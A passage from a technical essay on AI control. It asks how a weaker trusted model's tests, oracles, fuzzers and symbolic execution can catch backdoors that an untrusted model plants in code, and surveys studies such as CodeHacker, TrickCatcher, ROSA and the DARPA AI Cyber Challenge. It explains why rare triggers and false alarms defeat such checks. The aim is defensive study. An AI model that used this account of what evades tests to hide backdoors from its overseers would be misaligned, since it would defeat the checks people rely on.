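The chance that a blind test triggers a bug can be calculated from how rare the failing inputs are. An aimed test's success is harder to predict because it depends on whether the model can work out a failing input from the code. A contestant's rare bug usually comes from a flaw in the reasoning behind the algorithm, which no single line of the program reveals. A planted condition may be easy to see in the code, as it is in the summing function, or it may be as hard to interpret as an accidental flaw. REFUTE's 9% therefore shows how badly the models of early 2025 did when the code gave no obvious hint, but it doesn't predict how many backdoors an aimed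 test would catch.

### What newer models can do

Scores on these tasks rose considerably in 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because researchers gave them better tools. CodeHacker, the automated hacking system that Shi and colleagues published in February 2026, has both a better model and better tools.

The system first tests its validator with inputs that break the rules, to see whether any get through, and with unusual but legal inputs, to see whether any are wrongly rejected. It tests the *checker*, the program that decides whether an output is correct, in much the same way. It then fixes any flaws these tests expose in either one. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases.

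A code analyst component then reads the target program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected flaws, and uses Python for calculations such as whether an intermediate value will overflow. Three other components generate test inputs. One writes an input aimed at the suspected flaw, with up to five rounds of refinement. Another produces inputs near the limits of what the problem allows, and the third handles the rare programs that rely on hashing.

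Shi and colleagues tested the system on programs that had passed the tests in the CodeContests+ dataset but failed the official ones. Having passed one set of tests, these programs were harder to break than a random wrong submission, but easier than the programs in REFUTE that had also passed the official tests.

| Model inside CodeHacker | Hack success with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
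| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (preview) | 35.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

Qwen3-32B broke 43.8% of programs in TestCase-Eval with a single input and no tools, but only 23.6% of those in this table with tools and several attempts. The most likely explanation is that programs that have already passed some tests are harder to break.

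The choice of model matters much more here than it did in TestCase-Eval. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B, and it lost most of that lead when Shi and colleagues turned its reasoning off. The system's individual components matter less. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the code analyst lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points, and removing the generator of extreme inputs lowered it by 1.3. Removing the refinement loop had the largest effect, at 4.8 points. A good system therefore doesn't make up for a weak model, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on one.

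Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, report higher scores with newer models. Solvita is a system for solving contest problems that includes a hacking agent much like CodeHacker's. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on programs whose official verdicts they knew. The hacking agent alone caught 82.7% to 87.6% of the wrong programs, depending on the model. Combined with another agent that builds a general set of tests, it caught 88.1% to 92.8%.

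Li and colleagues also measured how often the system rejected correct programs, which most of these studies leave out. The false alarm rate was 7.1% to 9.5% for the hacking agent alone and 4.0% to 5.9% for the combination. A few of these alarms were justified, as manual checks confirmed that the system's tests were better than the official ones for 15.6% to 19.6% of the problems where it rejected a program that the official judge had accepted.

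A detection rate around 90% with a false alarm rate around 5% would be very useful for ordinary bugs. But the test set's definition doesn't require its wrong programs to fail rarely, so these scores are more like TestCase-Eval's blind scores than REFUTE's. Li and colleagues also report that the hacking agent was good at finding implementation mistakes but almost never succeeded when the bug depended on deep mathematics.

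The most recent result, on larger programs, comes from *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026). It gave six coding agents the written specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The agents wrote these tests blind, without seeing the code. To score the tests, the researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each application, each breaking one requirement in the specification. The mutants are well hidden by the standards of such work. For 73% of them, exactly one of the typically several hundred tests in the reference set fails.

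The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models between 19.3% and 37.9%. The same agents were much better at writing the applications than at testing them. Working from the same specifications, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that passed 92.7% of the reference tests. REFUTE had found a similar gap with much older models and much shorter programs.

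The agents wrote too few tests and left out combinations of inputs. In one example, the specification requires a command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignores the second one. Claude Opus 5 caught the mutant by testing the command with two paths, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one and missed it. Egashira and colleagues don't think that the agents misunderstood the specifications, because letting them run the correct application while they wrote their tests left the scores unchanged. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its low setting to 46.5% at its highest.

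Even these scores probably overstate how well the models would catch backdoors. Every mutant breaks a requirement stated in the specification, so a tester who checked it line by line could catch them all, but no specification for the summing function would mention 418,207. The researchers also used the correct application to discard faulty tests before scoring. For Claude Opus 5, 3.9% of tests failed on the correct application, so a set of 600 would contain about 23 faulty ones. Without a correct application to filter them out, nearly every clean program would look broken.

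### Bugs in real projects

Contest problems are precise and self-contained, unlike most software that people use. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash with tests by human programmers on 29 historical bugs from open-source Python projects. A test got credit if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the developers' fixed version. The model's tests caught 20 of the 29 bugs (69%), while the human tests caught 5 (17.2%).

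The model did better here, whereas people were far ahead in TestCase-Eval, but the two sides had very different information. The programmers had written general tests before the bug came to light, or without it in mind. The model could use a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, which shows the exact lines the developers changed. For a function in the video downloader youtube-dl that reads subtitle times, the model's test tries ".5s", with comments explaining that the buggy version will fail to recognise a time that starts with a decimal point.

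Vathana and colleagues say they did not compare the model's ability with that of human testers on equal terms, because the humans lacked information the model had. They expect the model's advantage to disappear without that information. They recommend using a model this way when a developer has just fixed a bug and wants a test to stop it from returning. The sample is also small and covers only one model.

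The study does show how much a tester gains from knowing where to look. On a larger set of 52 tasks that included the 29 bugs, the model's tests ran 88.5% of the lines of code and the human tests ran 84.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the large difference in bugs caught came from the choice of inputs and what the tests checked. For the backdoored summing function, the patch would delete the condition containing 418,207. Even a weak model could write the right test after seeing that patch, but an overseer who had it would already have found the backdoor.

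## How does the weaker model know that an output is wrong?

Suppose the trusted model's tests do include the list [418207, 600000], and the summing function returns 18,208. That number doesn't look wrong. To catch the backdoor without a reference solution, the trusted model has to compute the correct answer, 18,207, or have some other evidence that 18,208 is wrong.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests trigger a wrong output without detecting it. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks, and kept 6,066 faulty programs that each failed fewer than a quarter of the available tests. They then had a language model write tests for each program and selected sets of those tests using three standard measures of thoroughness.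 On average, the selected tests made 32% to 39% of the faulty programs give a wrong output, depending on the measure, but caught the error in only 1% to 2% of the programs.

### Tests that copy the fault

This is partly because the model wrote its tests for a program that was already faulty. A model that infers a program's intended behavior from its code may instead describe what the program actually does. Shown the backdoored summing function, it might trace the code for [418207, 600000], get 18,208 and record that as the expected answer. The test would then trigger the backdoor and still pass, but it would fail if someone removed the backdoor.

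*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls a test "misguided" if it passes on the buggy program and fails on the fixed one. Models wrote substantially more misguided tests when they saw the buggy program than when they saw the fixed one. Only 2.98% of the tests they wrote from buggy code were effective, meaning that they failed on the buggy program and passed on the fixed one. Reasoning models tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code, perhaps because they are better at working out what the code does.

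Letting a model revise its tests can make this worse. When a test fails, the fault may lie in the program or in the test, and the easiest repair is to change the expected answer to whatever the program returned. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that this can hide the violation the test was meant to reveal. They also point out that hiding the code from the model doesn't help if the model works from a description generated from that code.

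This is awkward for aimed tests, because the tester has to read the program to find the trigger. The obvious remedy is to have one copy of the trusted model read the code and propose inputs, and have another copy, which sees only the problem statement, work out the expected outputs.

Hamidi and colleagues tried something close to this. They took the inputs that had triggered faults and asked a model to write the expected result from the task description, without showing it the code. If the new test crashed, the model could repair it up to five times. For test sets picked by mutation score, the detection rate rose from about 2% to about 8.5%, averaged over every pairing of code-writing model and benchmark. These sets triggered about 32% of the faults, so the new tests caught only about a quarter of the faults they triggered. The best single detection rate was 28.6%, up from 1%.

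The exact figures deserve some caution because the detection rate didn't change at all for test sets picked by the lines or branches they cover. Hamidi and colleagues say they anticipated this because only the tests' expected results had changed, but better expected results should help any test set that triggers a fault.

None of these experiments used planted faults. A model that would accept a subtle mistake in an algorithm may still notice that a line adding 1 whenever a list starts with 418,207 doesn't belong. But then it has found the backdoor by reading the code, and the test only confirms it.

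### Working out the answer directly

When the model can't see the code, the simplest approach is for it to read the problem, pick an input and state the correct output. This is easy for the summing function, but harder problems can require carrying out a long algorithm without a mistake.

Li and Yuan (2024) checked how often the answers stated in model-written tests were right in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*. They had four models write up to five tests per problem and ran a correct program on each test. About 84% of GPT-4's tests were correct on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming exercises, and about 58% were correct on 39 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. On the hard problems, the figure was 39% at best for GPT-3.5 and 12% for StarChat, a small open model. Most of the bad tests had an acceptable input but a wrong answer.

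Li and Yuan then split the work between two copies of the model. The first only chose inputs, and the second worked out each answer in small steps by writing and running snippets of Python. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the hard problems to 72%. The second copy no longer had to do the arithmetic itself, but it still had to interpret the problem correctly.

These models are long out of date, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. The drop from easy to hard problems matters more than the absolute figures, because overseers have the most reason to use an untrusted model on problems that are hard for the trusted one.

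### Writing a slow program to compare with

The trusted model can make better use of the computer by writing a second program and comparing its outputs with those of the first. The second program can be slow and simple, so the trusted model may be able to write it even when it can't write a fast solution.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a standard problem that amounts to finding the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns. Fast algorithms exist, but a programmer who doesn't know them can try every possible set of roads, discard those that leave a town cut off, and keep the cheapest of the rest. With 20 possible roads there are about a million sets, which a computer can check in seconds. Each extra road doubles the number of sets, so this *brute-force* program can only check answers for small inputs and can't catch a backdoor that acts only on large ones.

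When models ran random searches on the REFUTE programs with their own brute-force program as the oracle, an average of 35% of all attempts ended in a false counterexample, an input that didn't show the tested program to be wrong. The input was invalid in 14% of those cases, and the brute-force program was wrong in the other 86%.

Even the best model in the experiment, o3-mini, failed in 32% of its attempts because its brute-force program was wrong, compared with 28% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the worst model. The four models tested produced, on average, about seven false counterexamples for every genuine one, even though every program in the benchmark was wrong.

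The search tends to expose errors in the brute-force program, which helps explain why models that could solve nearly half of these problems so often failed to write one that worked. It stops at the first disagreement, whichever program causes it, and REFUTE's wrong programs give the right answer on most inputs. If a brute-force program is wrong on one input in a thousand and a backdoor acts on one in a million, the first disagreement will come from the brute-force program about 999 times in 1,000. The tester can correct the brute-force program and resume the search, but each time someone has to work out which of the two was wrong.

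The rarer the trigger, the more accurate the oracle has to be, so an oracle that is good enough to find ordinary bugs may be useless for finding a backdoor.

### Asking several programs

If one extra program is unreliable, the trusted model can write several and take the most common output as the right answer. Suppose each of three programs has a 10% chance of being wrong on a given input. If their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if their mistakes all come from the same misreading of the problem, all three are wrong together 10% of the time, and voting doesn't help. Liang and colleagues note that copies of one model working from the same context tend to make related errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

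Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, found a different problem with voting. They studied 366 human-written and 151 AI-written programs that had passed their existing tests but still contained a bug. In one example, a program should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but it only checks that they add up to 17, so it also accepts 5, 4 and 8.

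The TrickCatcher system gives a model the program and the problem statement and prompts it to repair any bugs it finds. It repeats this to get several variants and discards any that fail the existing tests. The model also writes a generator of random inputs. The system then runs the original program and the remaining variants on each input and compares the outputs.

Since the variants are edited copies of the original, many of them keep its bug, and a majority vote would confirm the wrong answer. TrickCatcher therefore ignores variants whose output matches the original's. If any variant's output differs, TrickCatcher raises an alarm and takes the most common differing output as correct.

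The table gives results for the AI-written programs, with GPT-3.5 as the model. The last column counts only the alarms that the same methods raised on correct programs because of a wrong expected answer.

| Method | Tests that exposed the bug, leaving out false alarms | Alarms that were right | False alarms per 100 tests of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states the answer | 1.2% | 8.3% | 29.5 |
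| Majority vote, 2 programs | 23.4% | 53.5% | 14.0 |
| Majority vote, 10 programs | 22.3% | 90.4% | 1.7 |
| TrickCatcher, 2 variants | 32.8% | 85.1% | 2.6 |
| TrickCatcher, 10 variants | 37.1% | 83.1% | 5.0 |

A majority vote raises fewer alarms as programs are added, and its false alarms fall from 14.0 to 1.7 per 100 tests, whereas TrickCatcher raises more as variants are added, because one variant that disagrees is enough to trigger an alarm. TrickCatcher still exposed the bugs more often than voting did. On the human-written programs, 29% of the tests exposed the bug with ten variants, and 70% to 78% of the alarms were right. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, the figures for the AI-written programs rose to 44% and 90%.

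The comparison with voting isn't entirely fair, because the voting method used programs written from the problem statement alone and inputs written without a generator. Some of those inputs were invalid, which caused about 26 additional false alarms per 100 tests.

A variant can be useful without being correct on every input. Liu and colleagues found that 15% to 23% of the variants that supplied a right answer were buggy on other inputs. Similarly, any variant that drops the backdoor's condition containing 418,207 will give the right sum for [418207, 600000], even if the model has broken something else. A majority vote could fail if most variants kept the condition, while TrickCatcher needs only one variant that dropped it. But one of the random inputs still has to begin with 418,207.

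### Letting programs and tests vote on each other

CodeT extends the idea of voting. The model writes many candidate programs and tests, any of which may be wrong, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It then chooses a program based on both how many tests it passes and how many other programs behave like it, on the reasoning that correct programs agree with each other while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. CodeT is meant for choosing a program, but an overseer could compare the chosen program's outputs with those of the untrusted model's program.

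Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured how much a small model gains from choosing among its programs with its own tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, a compressed model with 7 billion parameters solved 46.3% of the tasks in one attempt. Generating 50 programs and choosing among them with CodeT and the model's own tests raised this to 53.5%. Choosing with the benchmark's tests instead raised it to 67.9%, so about two thirds of the possible gain depended on tests the model did not write.

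Galanti and colleagues traced the remaining failures to three causes, this time with 500 programs per task. Sometimes none of the programs was right, which happened on 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Sometimes the tests contained enough information but CodeT still picked the wrong program, which lowered the score by 4 to 8 percentage points across the benchmarks. Sometimes a right and a wrong program gave identical results on every test, so no voting rule could have separated them, and this lowered the score by 5 to 19 points.

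Unless a test triggers the backdoor, the backdoored summing function passes and fails the same tests as a clean one, so CodeT would put them in the same group.

Voting is also less reliable when the trusted model is weaker than the untrusted model that wrote the code. If ten programs by the trusted model agree on one answer and the untrusted model's program gives another, the untrusted model's answer may be correct because it is the more capable model. The overseer can side with the majority on easy problems, but on hard ones the disagreement shows only that the answers need checking.

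### Checking a relation between outputs

A tester that doesn't know the right answer can sometimes check a relation that must hold between two outputs, called a *metamorphic relation*. The order of a list doesn't affect its sum, so the summing function should return the same result for [418207, 600000] and [600000, 418207]. The backdoored version returns 18,208 for the first and 18,207 for the second. At least one must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

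Whether a test catches the backdoor depends on the relation it checks. Adding a zero to the end of a list shouldn't change the sum either, but the backdoored function returns 18,208 for both [418207, 600000] and [418207, 600000, 0]. The answers are wrong but equal, so the relation holds and the test passes.

A relation can also have unstated conditions. Liang and colleagues warn that a plausible relation may be invalid for some inputs. For example, raising one number in the list by 5 raises the result by 5 only if the sum doesn't cross a multiple of 1,000,000, because the function returns the remainder after dividing by 1,000,000. A clean function returns 999,998 for [400000, 599998] but 3 for [400005, 599998], so a test that omits this condition would wrongly fail it.

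For some problems, the weaker model can judge an output on its own, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It can check a sorted list without sorting anything, by confirming that the items are in order and that none has been added or lost. Such a test can still be too strict. In Liang and colleagues' example, a test that expects items of equal rank in one particular order will reject a correct program if the requirements allow any order.

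Checks like these don't rely on a second program that could have its own errors, and a weak model can apply them as well as a strong one. But the model has to think of them, and for many programs there are few to find. For example, no one can confirm that a tax calculation is right from its output alone.

### How wrong oracles become false alarms

A wrong oracle can miss a backdoor, as a misguided test does, or flag clean code. Suppose the trusted model writes its own version of the summing function as an oracle. The oracle adds up the list and, to get the remainder, subtracts 1,000,000 once if the sum is at least that large. This works for every list of two numbers, because their sum never reaches 2,000,000. For [999999, 999999, 3], the sum is 2,000,001, so the right answer is 1, but the oracle gives 1,000,001.

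About one in six random lists of three numbers adds up to 2,000,000 or more. A hundred such lists would almost certainly include several, and the oracle would report a clean function as faulty on each of them.

Rare triggers make the problem worse because catching them takes so many tests. If the trusted model states each answer itself and gets 99% of them right, with independent mistakes, a set of 100 tests will flag 63% of clean programs. To keep the false alarm rate down to 1%, the model would have to get 99.99% of the answers right. To keep the same rate over the 3 million random tests needed for the summing function, it could make only about one mistake in 300 million answers.

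Using a program as the oracle avoids this build-up of errors, since a correct program stays correct however many tests it is used on. The false alarm rate is then roughly the chance that the oracle is wrong on at least one test input. If brute-force programs are wrong as often as in REFUTE, this rate is about 30%. If an overseer checks 1,000 programs, of which 10 contain a backdoor, and the tests hit all 10 triggers, the overseer gets 10 genuine alarms and about 297 false ones. Only about 3% of the alarms are then genuine.

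TrickCatcher's average of 5 false alarms per 100 tests doesn't show how they are spread across programs. It could be that 5% of correct programs fail every test, or that nearly all of them fail a few. If a single failed test is enough to flag a program, an overseer could tolerate the first case but not the second. The actual spread is probably somewhere in between, since a mistake in a variant often affects many inputs.

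The frequency of disagreement helps the overseer judge whether the oracle or the function is wrong. The faulty oracle above disagrees with the clean function on one list in six, while the backdoored function disagrees with a correct oracle on one list in a million. If the two disagree often, the oracle is probably wrong, because ordinary tests would usually have caught such a common fault in the function. A single disagreement in a million tests is more suspicious, although an honest mistake in the oracle can be just as rare.

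Each alarm also comes with a specific input and two competing answers, so the overseer only has to work out the correct answer for that input. For the summing function, that means adding up a short list, but a hard problem could take an expert hours. Liu and colleagues consider false alarms more harmful than missed bugs because false alarms undermine the credibility of the whole method.

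## Can automated search through the code lead tests to the trigger?

A blind tester has almost no chance of hitting the trigger in the summing function, but the number 418,207 appears in the code. A trusted model that overlooks the number, or doesn't understand what it does, can still run a tool that searches for inputs that reach every part of the program.

### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

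The simplest fuzzers generate inputs at random and learn nothing from the results. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input runs, and it uses that record to decide what to try next. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, describe how this works in AFL++, a popular open-source fuzzer:

1. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, called *seeds*.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it slightly at random.
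3. It runs the program on the changed input and records each jump from one block of code to another.
4. If the input caused a jump that no earlier input had caused, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the input away. Then it goes back to step 2.

Suppose a program does something unusual only when its input starts with the letters "cat", and it checks the letters one at a time. Each letter takes up one byte, which has 256 possible values, so three random bytes spell "cat" about once in 17 million tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs far fewer tries. An input that starts with "c" passes the first check and runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it until the second letter is right too, and then the third.

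### Comparisons with a fixed number

The backdoored summing function checks for its trigger number in a single comparison. A list that begins with 418,206 runs the same code as one that begins with 5, so the fuzzer gets no feedback when it is close and has to guess the whole number, just as a blind tester would. Comparisons like this used to stop fuzzers, and they matter a lot for backdoors because a secret password or command is often a fixed value in the code.

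One remedy, from 2016, is to split the comparison before fuzzing starts. A 32-bit integer takes up four bytes, which for 418,207 are 0, 6, 97 and 159. A tool can replace the single comparison with four smaller ones, each of which runs only if the one before it succeeded. Each correct byte now leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input that contains it. Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so the whole number takes at most 1,024, whereas guessing all four bytes together could take 4.3 billion. A real fuzzer needs more than 1,024 tries, though not billions, because it also uses many of them on other parts of the input.

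Splitting helps less when a program reads its numbers as text, since changing one digit can change several of the stored bytes. Another technique tracks which part of the input reaches a comparison and changes that part to match the value it is compared with. AFL++ now includes both, so a constant like 418,207 is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Solving for the input

A *symbolic execution* tool runs the program with unknowns in place of actual input values, so it doesn't have to guess them. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that whenever the program reaches a condition that depends on an unknown, the tool splits the run in two and notes what must be true on each side. The tool then passes the accumulated conditions to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy them all.

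Suppose the summing function is given a list of two numbers, x and y. When the tool reaches the planted condition, it follows one path where x equals 418,207 and another where x has any other value. The solver might return [418207, 0] for the first path and [0, 0] for the second. Running the function on both lists executes every line.

Larger programs are harder to search because the number of paths can double at every condition, so twenty independent conditions give about a million paths. Loops can also multiply the paths. Zhu and colleagues describe a function for reading image files in which a 16-bit number in the file sets how many entries to read. The tool may split the run at each of up to 65,535 repetitions and never get past the loop. Even a single path can be too hard for the solver if its conditions involve difficult arithmetic, such as products of several unknowns.

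In 2017, these difficulties could stop the standard tools on very small programs. For *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) wrote 62 short test programs. Each contains a harmless "bomb" that goes off only if the tool can handle one known difficulty, such as loops or decimal numbers. Of the three tools tested, Angr set off 21 bombs, KLEE 9 and Triton 3. Raising the time limit from 5 minutes to 30 made no difference.

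Language models have improved these results considerably. In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) compared three approaches on 53 programs from the same benchmark.

| Approach | Bombs triggered, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| KLEE with an ordinary solver | 17–21 |
| A model largely replaces the solver | 33–35 |
| A model writes helper code for the solver | 45–50 |

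The helper code deals with the fragments that the solver can't handle. If a condition depends on the sine of the input, for instance, the model writes a procedure that works backwards from the sine to a suitable input, and the solver handles the other conditions. The model often gets this wrong. Of 100 such attempts that Bouras and Mechtaev examined, 37 produced defective code and only 45 led to an input that reached the target. But the system runs each proposed input on the original program, so a bad procedure wastes time but doesn't cause a false alarm.

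That suits a trusted model well, because its mistakes matter little. The model also doesn't seem to need to be very strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest of the three models tested, triggered 50 bombs, compared with 49 for GPT-5 and 45 for DeepSeek V3.2. But all three were capable models when they came out, so the experiment doesn't show how weak a model can be and still find the triggers.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by having a model rewrite the program into a form that is easier to analyse. The system uses the rewritten version only to generate inputs, which it then runs on the original, so the two versions don't have to behave the same way. Within a minute per program, the system reached every line in 50 of the 53 programs, 38 more than KLEE did alone.

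The benchmark programs average about 21 lines, and results on longer programs are much weaker. On four widely used open-source programs, Bouras and Mechtaev's system ran 56% of the lines at best, compared with 26% for the best version of KLEE. A backdoor could still be in the 44% of lines that their system didn't run.

### Noticing that a backdoor has acted

A fuzzer can trigger a backdoor without detecting it, because fuzzers normally watch for crashes and a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA to solve this problem. It uses AFL++ to generate inputs and adds an oracle based on *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

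ROSA is based on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar effects on the system. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with sudo, a Unix program that runs a command as another user after checking a password. They imagine a backdoored version that also accepts the fixed password "let_me_in". Any wrong password should make sudo print an error message. If one makes sudo run the command instead, sudo's system calls will differ from those for the other wrong passwords. The assumption is a metamorphic relation, like the rule that reordering a list shouldn't change its sum, so ROSA doesn't need the correct output for comparison.

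ROSA judges how similar two inputs are by the code they run. For the first minute, it fuzzes the program and collects inputs that each run a different combination of code. It treats these as examples of normal behaviour. For the rest of the session, it compares every new input with the collected example that ran the most similar code. If one of the two used a type of system call that the other didn't, ROSA reports the pair, unless the report would repeat an earlier one.

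A person then has to check each report, because two harmless inputs can also differ in this way. Each check takes about two minutes. In one genuine case, the extra system calls gave the program administrator rights and opened a command shell, which a file server has no reason to do when someone asks for help with a command.

The first phase could also go wrong if the fuzzer triggered the backdoor that early, because ROSA would then store the backdoor's behaviour as normal. This happened in about 6% of runs but never prevented detection. A longer first phase produces fewer false reports but makes this contamination more likely. Kokkonis and colleagues tried durations from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and chose one minute.

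### Seventeen backdoors

No public collection of backdoors existed for testing such a tool, so Kokkonis and colleagues built one. Seven of its 17 backdoors are authentic, four from router software and three from attacks on the open-source programs PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The remaining ten are synthetic. One is the sudo example, and a researcher who hadn't worked on ROSA planted the other nine in programs from an existing fuzzing benchmark. The developers then ran ROSA on those nine without knowing how the backdoors worked.

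ROSA ran ten times on each of 17 backdoors, for eight hours at a time. It found all 17 at least once and 11 of them in every run. Successful runs took an hour and a half on average to find the backdoor. A person had to check an average of about 7 suspicious inputs per backdoor.

The exception was a backdoor in a Belkin router, which ROSA missed in all ten runs when it started from standard web requests. Kokkonis and colleagues then gave it simpler seeds that contained little besides a web address, and ROSA found the backdoor in 7 of 10 runs. The claim that ROSA found every backdoor depends on this second attempt, for which the testers had picked a likely place to look.

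Counting the extra runs, ROSA succeeded in 156 of 180. In the 24 failures, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. The oracle recognised such an input whenever the fuzzer produced one, so the hard part for these programs was still finding the trigger.

The Belkin runs also give an idea of how ROSA would behave on a clean program. In the ten runs that never triggered the backdoor, ROSA still left a person with 2 to 6 inputs to check. An overseer who treated every report as proof of a backdoor would probably flag a large share of clean programs. The detection results therefore depend on someone competent checking the reports, and Kokkonis and colleagues didn't test whether a language model could do that.

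They also compared ROSA with STRINGER, a 2017 tool that searches a program, without running it, for fixed pieces of text likely to be part of a trigger.

| | ROSA | STRINGER |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found, out of 17 | 17 | 4 |
| Authentic backdoors found, out of 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Time to find one | 1.5 hours on average | 4 seconds to 6 minutes |
| Items to check by hand, on average | 7 inputs | 308 pieces of text |

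STRINGER is so fast that an overseer might run it anyway, but it relies on guesses about what triggers look like, and most of the backdoors didn't fit them. It would also find nothing in the summing function, whose trigger is a number. ROSA's developers ran the comparison on a benchmark they had assembled themselves. They could compare ROSA only with STRINGER because the three other published tools were no longer available or no longer ran.

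### Programs that only return a number

ROSA would miss the backdoor in the summing function too. The function makes the same system calls whether it returns 18,207 or 18,208, so ROSA's oracle would find no difference. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to make unusual system calls to affect its surroundings in any meaningful way. That is reasonable for a backdoor meant to give someone control of a computer, but a wrong number in a payment or a drug dose can do harm without them.

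The fuzzer is still useful for such programs, provided the trusted model supplies a different oracle, such as a slow program of its own. Coverage guidance also reduces the number of inputs to check against that oracle. The first time an input beginning with 418,207 runs the planted line, the fuzzer saves that input because it reached new code, while discarding nearly all the others. The trusted model then needs to check only the saved inputs.

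The trusted model also raises fewer false alarms when it has fewer answers to give. A model that gets 99% of its answers right would wrongly flag about 18% of clean programs if it judged 20 saved inputs for each, compared with 63% if it judged 100 tests for each. The reduction is smaller for large programs because the search saves more inputs. In the ROSA experiments, AFL++ saved an average of 167 inputs for sudo and more than 12,000 for a library that reads XML files.

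### What a coverage report adds

The same record of which code has run is useful even without a fuzzer. Most programming languages have tools that list the lines a set of tests never ran. After 100 ordinary tests of the backdoored summing function, such a tool would list only the line that adds 1. In such a short function, the trusted model would only have to check what that line is for. This is the idea behind MITRE's advice to inspect code that live tests never execute.

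The list of unrun code is much longer for a large program, and most of it is harmless, because programs contain a lot of code for rare errors and unusual settings that ordinary tests seldom reach. In Bouras and Mechtaev's experiments, more than half of libexpat, an XML reader with nearly 12,000 lines, remained unrun even in their best result. The trusted model would still have thousands of lines to read. Tests that run more of the program shorten the list, so even tests that find nothing wrong can leave the model less to read.

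A coverage report can't show that the lines that ran are correct. For example, a line that divides by the difference between two inputs runs on every test but fails only when the inputs are equal. The report also can't list missing code, such as an omitted check on a user's permissions. Even the tests that Hamidi and colleagues selected for thoroughness triggered the bugs in fewer than 40% of their faulty programs. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence that a program is clean. When the report lists only a few unrun lines, though, it is a good guide to what to read next.

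### A contest with planted faults

The largest trial of models combined with fuzzers is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, compares the challenge with an earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016. Systems in the earlier contest used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution on simplified programs, while the AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software and encouraged teams to use language models.

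Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the August 2025 final. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for access to language models. The scored projects contained 63 planted faults. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelled on past vulnerabilities, so that the models couldn't recall them from training data. A system earned between 1 and 2 points, depending on speed, for an input that exposed a fault, for instance by causing a crash, and more for a working repair.

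Six teams used models to write seeds for their fuzzers. In every case the model wrote a Python script to generate the input instead of writing the input directly. Using a script also works better for puzzle programs. Some teams had the model study code that the fuzzer couldn't reach and write an input that would reach it. Five teams also had models look for faults and write inputs to trigger them. When an input failed to trigger the fault, they passed it to the fuzzer, since a few random changes might be enough to make it work. Only the winner, Team Atlanta, used a form of symbolic execution to generate inputs.

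Team Atlanta earned 79.6 points for triggering inputs. Each input earned at most 2 points, so at least 40 succeeded, though some of these may have exposed real faults that nobody had planted. The second-best score for triggering inputs, 70.1, went to the team 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on ordinary fuzzing and used models only in supporting roles such as writing seeds. This is encouraging for an overseer with a weak trusted model, because it suggests that a good fuzzer can find many triggering inputs with little help from a model. However, the scores are a poor measure of skill, because several systems broke down partway through, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in the final ranking to reliability.

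The systems have since been useful outside the contest. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Team Atlanta's system to run on ordinary computers and used it to find 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in 8 open-source projects.

In some important ways, the contest was easier than looking for a backdoor. Its organisers modelled the faults on accidental ones and had no reason to make them as hard to trigger as possible. Many of the faults produced a crash or another clear signal, so the systems could detect them without working out the program's correct output. In two thirds of the scored projects, the systems also only had to examine a recent change to the code. The changes that contained planted faults were at most about 1,400 lines long, even in projects with hundreds of thousands of lines. An overseer who asks an untrusted model for a whole program has to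 examine all of it.

### Triggers that nobody can compute from the code

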